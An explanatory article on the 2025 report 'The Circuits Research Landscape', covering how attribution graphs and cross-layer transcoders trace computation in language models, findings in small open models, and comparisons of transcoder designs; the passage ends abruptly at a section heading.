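# "The Circuits Research Landscape" (2025): what five organisations found with attribution graphs

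## What is the report, and how does an attribution graph work?

*The Circuits Research Landscape: Results and Perspectives* is a research report on tracing the computation inside language models, the AI systems that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Eighteen researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind wrote it and published it in August 2025 on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internal workings of models. Its main subject is the attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps that led a model to its next token on one prompt.

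Engineers train a language model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Nobody writes down the steps the finished model uses to get from a prompt to an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps and describe them in terms people can follow. "The Circuits Research Landscape", by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, compares this work with biology, where researchers also study mechanisms that no one designed and use different tools for molecules, organs and ecosystems.

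### Where the report came from

Anthropic introduced the method on 27 March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), mostly using a small research model with 18 layers. A companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. No public code for building the graphs was available until 29 May, when Anthropic released a free library called circuit-tracer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in the company's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library, and Decode built it into Neuronpedia so that people could make graphs in a browser. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, counted almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, and the August report puts the total above 7,000.

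Two other groups wrote their own versions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a library called Attribute. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the company rebuilt the graph-making code internally and tried it on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. These replications used independent code but were less independent in other ways. Several of the method's inventors also co-wrote the report, and *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), the newsletter that announced the report on 6 August, credits Anthropic with spending significant time helping other organisations implement the work properly.

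The report has four parts. The first places attribution graphs among other ways of studying models, such as observing their behaviour or testing for one particular concept, and recommends the graphs mainly as a source of hypotheses researchers might not have thought of. The second reports findings from small open models. For the third, four teams split the work of training and comparing eleven variants of the transcoder, the component the graphs depend on. The fourth is a long list of open questions.

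Several tools came out alongside it:

- circuit-tracer 0.2.0, which added support for cross-layer transcoders and used less memory
- trained cross-layer transcoders for two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B
- clt-training, EleutherAI's library for training such transcoders on few GPUs
- a two-part video tutorial, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*
- a way to run experiments on a graph directly in Neuronpedia's interface

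The *circuit-tracer* software has kept growing since. Its page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, lists transcoders for models as large as the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

### From neurons to features

Most language models are transformers. A transformer carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

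An MLP layer consists of simple units called neurons. Attempts to work out what each neuron does often fail because neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also point out in *circuit-tracer* that neurons often have some non-zero value, so it is hard to tell when one is really "on".

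Sparse dictionary methods get around this by translating the model's activity into a much longer list of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. The list is often 32 or more times as long as the vector it describes. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages of text on which it is most active and looks at the output tokens it promotes. Many features get sensible names this way, such as "Texas" or "about to say a sport", but not all respond to a single concept. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues used in a graph about Michael Jordan responded more strongly to the word "synergy".

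A transcoder is a dictionary of this kind for an MLP layer. It learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input, using sparse features in between. The better-known sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it was given, which helps show what a model represents at some point but doesn't explain the MLP's calculation. A transcoder replaces that calculation, so researchers can examine directly how an earlier feature affects a later one.

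### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The feature activations at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the pattern that one feature responds to. JumpReLU removes weak matches by setting a feature to zero if its input falls below a threshold, and otherwise passes the input on unchanged.

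The CLT then estimates the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ by adding up what the features at that layer and every earlier layer write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ write into layer $\ell$. Keeping only the term with $\ell' = \ell$ gives a per-layer transcoder (PLT), the simpler and older design. For a 12-layer model, a PLT needs 12 decoder matrices and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs 78. The report's comparisons generally justify the extra matrices.

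Training pulls in two directions. One part of the loss measures how far the estimates are from the true MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

The other part charges for every active feature $i$:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, which makes the penalty close to a count of active features. If the penalty didn't multiply activations by the length of the decoder vectors, training could lower it by shrinking all the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate, without making the activations any sparser.

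The reconstruction is never perfect. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active per token (this count is called L0), and the normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

### Two replacement models

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer swapped for the transcoder's estimate. It runs like the original, but its MLP calculations consist of features that people can inspect. It performs noticeably worse because errors in early layers feed into later ones. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. These cases excluded tokens that the original had predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 Small, with 589,824 features, reached 59% token accuracy.

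A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the transcoder's error at each layer and token position, the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one), and the divisors the model uses to normalise its vectors. They then add the errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values. On that prompt, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly.

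Freezing also makes the mathematics tractable. In an ordinary transformer, doubling one feature's activation would change the attention pattern and how strongly normalisation rescales the vector, so its effects on later features would not simply double. With both held fixed, attention moves information between tokens in set proportions. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier activations, and the only nonlinear step left is the feature's own threshold. The drawback is that the graph can show what attention carried from one token to another, but not why attention linked those tokens.

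### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on its prompt. It has four types of node:

- token nodes, for the tokens of the prompt
- feature nodes, each standing for one active feature at one token position
- error nodes, for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at a given layer and position
- output nodes, for the logits of likely next tokens

The circuit-tracer library includes just enough of the most likely next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

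Edges run forward from tokens, features and errors to later features and outputs. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$, the edge weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The connection strength adds up all the direct routes from the vectors that $s$ writes to the pattern that $t$ looks for, whether through the residual stream or through the frozen attention. Routes through other features do not count, since those appear in the graph as separate edges. The software finds all the edges into one target with a single backward pass through the model.

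Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 to a later feature. The edge between them has a weight of 1.5. If the only other edge into the later feature has a weight of −0.4, the later feature's total input is 1.1, and it is active if its threshold is lower than that. Because of the freezing, the weights of the edges into a feature always sum exactly to its input.

Error nodes have only outgoing edges. They raise or lower the activation of later features like any other node, but the graph doesn't show what caused them, so a researcher tracing a path backwards has to stop on reaching one.

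### The replacement score and pruning

How much of an answer does a graph explain? To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Each edge then gives the share of the target's input that comes from that source. The strength of a longer path is the product of its shares, and the influence of one node on another is the total over all paths between them. If $N$ is the matrix of shares, this total is

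$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $N^2$ collects the two-step paths, $N^3$ the three-step paths, and so on.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of paths from the tokens to the output that run entirely through features.

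To illustrate how the replacement score is calculated, suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature F and 0.2 from an error node. F in turn gets 0.75 of its input from a token and 0.25 from a second error node. The token's share of the output is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is the replacement score. The errors account for the other 0.4, with 0.2 coming directly and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 coming through F.

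The replacement score falls as paths get longer, because an error can enter at each step. If every node drew 90% of its input from features or tokens, a five-step path would keep only 59% of its influence. Ameisen and colleagues also use the completeness score, which penalises errors less. It is based on the share of each node's immediate inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, and gives more weight to influential nodes. One of their example graphs has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

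A complete graph is too big to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes with a score of 0.87.

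When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count whatever they removed as error. Otherwise, removing the parts that were hard to explain could make a graph look more complete. In the tiny example, deleting F would move its 0.8 to an error node and lower the score from 0.6 to zero.

Even a pruned graph usually contains several features with nearly the same role, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Researchers group these by hand into supernodes. The diagrams in published papers mostly show supernodes, so they depend on human judgement as well as the algorithm.

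### Why a graph is only a hypothesis

The local replacement model matches the original perfectly because researchers add the errors back in. Any transcoder, however bad, would match perfectly after the same correction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. A high replacement score shows that the path from tokens to output runs mostly through features, but the original model may have reached the same numbers by another path. Researchers use the term mechanistic faithfulness for whether the replacement model gets to its outputs by the same steps as the original.

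Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as "circuit hypotheses", which researchers must check by experiment. They usually do this by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation in the original model and looking at whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and these lead to a "say DAG" feature. The researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by flipping its sign. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes "DA", as expected from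 the graph.

Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost certainly suppress B, because the edge and the experiment measure the same connection and the researchers hold attention fixed in both. The effects further along are the informative part of a steering test. If, according to the graph, B excites C and C raises the probability of some word, then suppressing A should weaken C and make the word less likely. The original model could respond differently at these later steps, for example because features that were inactive at first become active and compensate.

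## What did the graphs reveal in small open models?

The companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* described ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on behaviours such as multi-step reasoning, planning ahead and holding back made-up answers. Later work turned to small open models, whose weights anyone can download. Lindsey and colleagues write that this work reproduced many of the original findings, but that the behaviours and mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Three of their four main examples concern mechanisms that researchers had already described using other methods, so they are more useful as tests of attribution graphs than as discoveries.

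### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A model could complete "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or by relying on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Both methods give the same answer, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, Lindsey and colleagues found both indirect and direct paths from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect paths, "Texas" features became active first and then activated "say Austin" features.

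Lin tested the two-step path by steering on a slightly different prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppressing the "Texas" features made the model answer Albany, the capital of New York. This fits the graph, since the "capital" features were still promoting state capitals but the information identifying the state was gone. Suppressing the "capital" features produced "Texas", and adding a California feature, which was not in the graph, produced Sacramento. Lin considers this strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

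Hanna and colleagues ran a similar test using a CLT with 2.5 million features. They found California features by making a second graph for a prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, in layers 16 to 21 only. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%.

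These experiments show that the later steps respond to features for the state. They are weaker evidence of how much of the normal answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because multipliers of −4 and 10 push the features well outside their usual range.

Hanna and colleagues also reproduced in Gemma a finding about languages from Haiku. Given the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", both models had separate features for the concept of basketball and for the output language. Gemma normally continued in Spanish, but when the researchers held the Spanish features at −2 times their original value, it continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

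### Clause boundaries

In the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file", "the file" may be what the suspect changed, in which case "he was arrested" could follow, or it may be the subject of the next clause, in which case "was discarded" could follow. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has features for "this token ends a clause" and "this token is a sentence's subject", and intervening on such features changes how the model continues the fragment.

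They give no figures for Llama. They credit *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024), which studied Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B and used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. That paper is still the best evidence that features of this kind exist and have an effect.

Hanna and Mueller gave the models fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill" and compared the probabilities that a comma or "was" would come next. A comma makes "the bill" the object of "signed", while "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. Pythia gave the comma a higher probability. Its early layers mostly contained features for single words, while later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. They then turned on the subject features at "bill", turned off the object features there, and moved the clause-ending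 signal from "bill" back to "signed". These changes made "was" more probable than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

The features Hanna and Mueller labelled are only part of the mechanism. They scored each circuit by how well its features alone reproduced the full model's behaviour, with 1 as a perfect match. The 65-feature circuit for the politician type of sentence scored 3.48, and a 155-feature circuit for another type scored 0.20. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma. Some of the influential features had no obvious connection with grammar, including one that is active only on the word "the".

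Pythia usually had features for both readings active at once, so it had not settled on one. Gemma could often answer questions about the sentences afterwards, such as whether a boy in the story had fed a chicken, but it used almost none of the same features to do so. Many of the most important features for answering simply promoted "Yes" or "No".

### Letters and rhymes

Language models receive text as tokens, not letters, so it is not obvious how they handle spelling. Lindsey and colleagues found features for properties such as "begins with the letter A" and "contains the letter i", especially on prompts about acronyms and rhymes.

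The features often fit the task badly. When a model had to find a word that rhymes with "bent", the graph showed dedicated "-ent" features, but also features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". One explanation is that the model combines several rough rules, and the right words score highest because they satisfy most of them. The other is that the transcoder has divided a single rhyme feature into pieces, a known problem called feature splitting. Lindsey and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right, and they don't name the models or describe any steering tests.

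Feature splitting is a serious possibility here because it affects even simple output features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the transcoders got larger.

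### Greater-than in GPT-2

Goodfire chose a task that researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should predict a two-digit number above 11. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had traced this ability to a group of MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire wanted to know whether a CLT would reveal the same mechanism.

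The researchers trained their CLT for GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens of web text, with an L0 of 79. From the graph for the 1711 prompt, they took the ten most likely outputs and the 16 features with the strongest edges to each, giving 160 features before they removed duplicates. They then ran about a hundred versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible ending year.

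For a feature $f$ in layer $\ell$ and an ending year $t$, the calculation is

$$\text{effect}(f,t) = a_f \left\langle \sum_{i \geq \ell} W_{dec,f}^{\ell \to i},\; W^U_t \right\rangle$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's activation and $W^U_t$ is the vector the model uses to score token $t$. The angle brackets mean a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Only $a_f$ depends on the starting year. A later start can therefore strengthen or weaken a feature's effects, or turn the feature off, but it can't move the point at which suppression turns into promotion. For the cut-off to follow the starting year, the model needs several features acting together.

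Goodfire picked out the features with the clearest or most interesting patterns by hand. Five of them show the range:

| Type of feature | Starting years that activate it | Ending years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| Narrow | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Very narrow | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Inverse | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| Parity | Odd | Even |

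The broad feature had the strongest edge to the output "18". In ordinary text, it is most active before later years in passages full of dates, including one date in Roman numerals. Its effect in this task is crude, since it promotes 62 even when the war started in 1790. Another broad feature isn't specific to dates, since it also responds before large prices, percentages and measurements.

The inverse feature pushes in the wrong direction, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence on one output. The parity feature ranked 6th of 146 for the output "20", although it doesn't help with the task, since 13 is just as valid an answer as 12. In other text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, but examples of where one feature is active are limited evidence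 for such a broad claim.

The CLT found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study, but it gave a messier picture of the mechanism. Some of the highest-ranking features depended much less on the starting year than the 2023 neurons did. Others covered such a small range that they looked like entries in a table. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty in training causes this narrowness.

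Goodfire lists several reasons for caution. A feature's role in this task often didn't match the text that activated it most, and the company could not say why. The formula comes from work on ordinary transformers and may not carry over to features that write to many layers. All the features came from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many, which may have filtered out distractions such as parity. Goodfire also looked only at the last token position. It reported no steering tests, so the study shows which features the CLT connects to the answer but not how changing them affects GPT-2.

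### Lookup tables or a helix?

The table-like features raise a wider problem, which is clearest in addition. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models represent numbers on a helix. One direction tracks the number's size, and others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A model can add by rotating around these circles. On a dial with ten positions, for example, moving 9 places on from 6 ends at 5. Several dials and the approximate size together identify the sum.

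Attribution graphs of addition show paths through features, not a helix. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found three main parallel paths. One handles the last digit, using a "lookup table" feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes sums ending in 5. The other two handle the size of the numbers, one roughly and one more precisely, and lead to features for sums near 92. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the sum's size stayed about the same but its last digit changed, and the model answered 98.

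There is a mathematical reason to expect some sort of lookup step. Suppose one feature had to respond to every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, with its input coming directly from the two numbers. Let $g(x,y)$ be its input minus its threshold, so that the feature is active when $g$ is positive. Since $x$ and $y$ contribute separately,

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same restriction applies to the model's own neurons, so the model needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum. The lookup features may reflect a real step in the calculation, even if the transcoder divides it up differently from the model.

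Lindsey and colleagues present the missing helix as a loss, saying that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not the shape in which the model holds it. Ameisen and colleagues, writing in March, saw more agreement with Kantamneni and Tegmark. In their view, the graphs show high- and low-precision versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, and some features resemble neurons from that study. Other features, such as those for sums that begin with 9, don't fit the trigonometric account. Ameisen and colleagues also accept that some of their less important, roughly periodic features could be artefacts of an underlying circular representation.

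Later work on a different task suggests how both descriptions could be right. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width, which requires keeping count of the characters in the current line. The researchers found ten features for the count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. These features are points along one smooth curve, which lies almost entirely in six dimensions of the residual stream. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and blending them recovers the positions in between. When the researchers replaced the model's position on the curve with the average position for another count, the model changed whether it broke the line.

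The geometric view explained things that would have been cumbersome to describe with features. For example, certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with a similar curve for line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near. Gurnee and colleagues say that stopping at the features incurs a "complexity tax", where the description is true but needlessly complicated. But they needed the features to find the curve. They had first tried without them and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

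Other researchers have since found related structure in smaller models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer in which a character-counting curve forms during training, at about the time it learns to place line breaks accurately. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* recovered features for position in open models, but found that the features' automatically generated labels often didn't reflect their role in counting. This supports the idea that sparse features can preserve a curve in pieces. It doesn't settle the dispute about addition, where nobody has yet shown that the lookup features fit together into a helix in the same way.

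### One prompt at a time

Because each graph covers a single prompt, it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how the model computes $x + y$, as Lindsey and colleagues put it. The Dallas graph shows the model using one fact, but not how it stores facts in general.

The addition study got further by using many more prompts. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, kept the features active on at least ten of them, and examined the fixed connections between those features. Most of the connections made sense, and together they gave a more general version of the 36 + 59 circuit. This method is hard to use outside such a small, regular domain because, across all text, features that are never active together can still have strong connections, which obscure the ones that matter. Lindsey and colleagues suggest automatically merging graphs from related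 prompts instead.

### When errors block the trace

Sometimes a graph is not much use even for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request to Claude 3.5 Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, with scrambled wording and mixed-up capitals to disguise its purpose. Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of Haiku's reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

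The CLT had learned to imitate the model on ordinary text, so its poor performance on text like this is not surprising. But someone would particularly want to know why a model refused or complied when a request was disguised. Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes block important circuits "in many cases", but they don't estimate how often.

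## Which kind of transcoder gives the best graphs, and can they be trusted?

Better transcoders are one way to reduce the influence of error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues compared a range of designs on GPT-2 Small, training each one on 100 million tokens and building attribution graphs for 260 prompts. They measured the replacement score (the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens) that each design reached for a given number of active features.

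A CLT needs many more weights per feature than a PLT. For GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, a CLT has 78 decoder matrices (12 for the features in layer 1, 11 for those in layer 2, and so on), while a PLT has 12. To keep the total sizes roughly equal, the researchers gave the PLTs four times as many features in each layer.

| Design | Features per layer | Encoder + decoder matrices | Total weights (approx.) |
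|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | 131,072 ($2^{17}$) | 12 + 12 | 2.4 billion |
| CLT | 32,768 ($2^{15}$) | 12 + 78 | 2.3 billion |
| Incremental CLT (explained below) | 98,304 ($3 \times 2^{15}$) | 12 + 12 | 1.8 billion |

### Why cross-layer transcoders score higher

With a few hundred or fewer active features per token, the CLTs did better than the PLTs, though not dramatically, despite having far fewer features. The order was the same on Llama 3.2 1B.

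Ameisen and colleagues had found a wider gap on one example prompt for their 18-layer model, where the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37. Both transcoders had 10 million features, but the CLT had many more parameters. When the two types were trained with the same amount of compute, they found CLTs better on some measures and about the same on others.

The completeness scores for those two graphs were almost identical (0.80 and 0.78), so most of the gap probably came from the number of steps. On another prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a PLT. If 79% of the influence survives each step, about 58% survives 2.3 steps and 42% survives 3.7, which is close to the actual scores.

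PLT paths are longer partly because models write the same information at several layers. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so information from an early layer fades unless later layers write it again. A PLT needs a new feature for each repetition, and if one is missing, the path breaks. A CLT can represent all the repetitions with one feature that writes to many layers.

### Activation functions

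The activation function determines which features are on. Besides JumpReLU, Lindsey and colleagues tried ReLU, which only removes negative values, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. They found little difference between the three. JumpReLU performed slightly better for CLTs on GPT-2, but it needed careful tuning, and bad settings left many features "dead" (never active). With TopK, researchers can choose the number of active features directly.

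In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues found a clearer difference in CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. Their version of TopK keeps the 360 strongest features across the whole model instead of ten in each layer.

| Activation function | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Dead features | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
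| TopK, ten per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

The new version does better because it can use more features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reproduce. The comparison with JumpReLU is less certain. The target was 360 active features, but the result was 452. "The Circuits Research Landscape" reports that many features die if this number falls too quickly, so different tuning might have helped.

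JumpReLU also had a higher replacement score than ordinary TopK despite reproducing the MLPs less accurately. Among transcoders of the same design, lower reconstruction error usually goes with a higher replacement score, but this doesn't hold reliably across designs.

### Skip connections, shared decoders and finetuning

Skip transcoders show the same mismatch. They add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, with no sparsity penalty. In theory, this could give a PLT some of the benefits of a CLT with less compute, because an early feature's output would also pass through the linear maps in later layers.

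On GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs, but their replacement scores were generally no better, except when very few features were active. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. Those errors can help reproduce the MLP's output, but they don't count towards the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped overall, though less than a CLT did.

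Incremental CLTs save memory by sharing a single decoder matrix per layer. A feature's activation at a given layer is the running total from its encoders there and in all earlier layers. Incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs of similar size. With a skip connection added, they matched CLTs, a result Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating when they published.

The team also finetuned a skip PLT on GPT-2's final predictions. They replaced all the MLPs at once and trained the transcoders to reduce the KL divergence, which measures how far the new predictions are from the original ones. The replacement model's predictions moved closer to GPT-2's, with the divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, and the unexplained variance hardly changed. But its graphs explained slightly less, with the replacement score dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

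In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found that transcoders trained in this end-to-end way on a four-layer model overfitted to their training objective. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues tried optimising the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### Sparsity and memory

A researcher can get a smaller graph by training a sparser transcoder or by pruning more heavily. Lindsey and colleagues recommend doing some of each, with a transcoder that has 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should contain. For a graph with 20 features per token, that means an L0 of 100 to 200. Pruning can be more selective than training because it removes the features that matter least to one particular output.

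The main obstacle to larger CLTs is decoder memory, which grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so a CLT for it needs 136 decoder matrices. Draye and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features per layer. Its decoders contain about 18 billion weights, while Llama 3.2 1B itself has little more than one billion.

They did this in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, using 300 million tokens. Their software divides the features among the GPUs and compresses the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. They report replacement scores of around 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama. Zhuo and colleagues have since released a CLT for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, although the cost kept them from training a larger one.

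### Does a better score mean a more faithful graph?

None of these scores measures mechanistic faithfulness, which is a particular concern for CLTs because much of their advantage seems to come from shorter paths. A path may be shorter because the CLT merged repeated features, or because it left out a real step.

Ameisen and colleagues saw this problem in March 2025. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. The CLT graph was easier to read, but it hid an interaction that appeared in the PLT graph, where the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph is wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark".

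The team also disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer, particularly in the size of the changes. Larger CLTs were, if anything, slightly less faithful, and PLTs did about as well as CLTs on this test.

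The graphs were better at predicting which features affect each other. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the graph's influence scores was 0.72.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed how a transcoder can go wrong even within a single layer. The model in this example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

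$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training data the same input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced all three 1s at once.

The extra feature reduces the sparsity penalty because it replaces three others. But the transcoder has memorised that input, while the original model treats each number separately and has no special response to it. In Olah's experiments, such features appeared when the combination of repetition and sparsity pressure was strong enough.

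Olah's suggested remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original model, each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature makes the three outputs depend on one another's inputs, so it shows up in the Jacobian even though the outputs are correct. Adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original model's removed the feature but left some of the other features slightly distorted.

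Shabalin and Piotrowski, who contributed to the August report's transcoder experiments, later compared Jacobians in real models. Their paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), found a similarity of only about 0.3 (1 would be a perfect match) between a transcoder and the MLP it replaced in Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons. The other features scored about 0.05 on their own.

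These figures are low, but it is hard to judge how poor they are. Olah expects superposition to blur the model's Jacobian, so even a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly, and he doesn't say what score a good one should get.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

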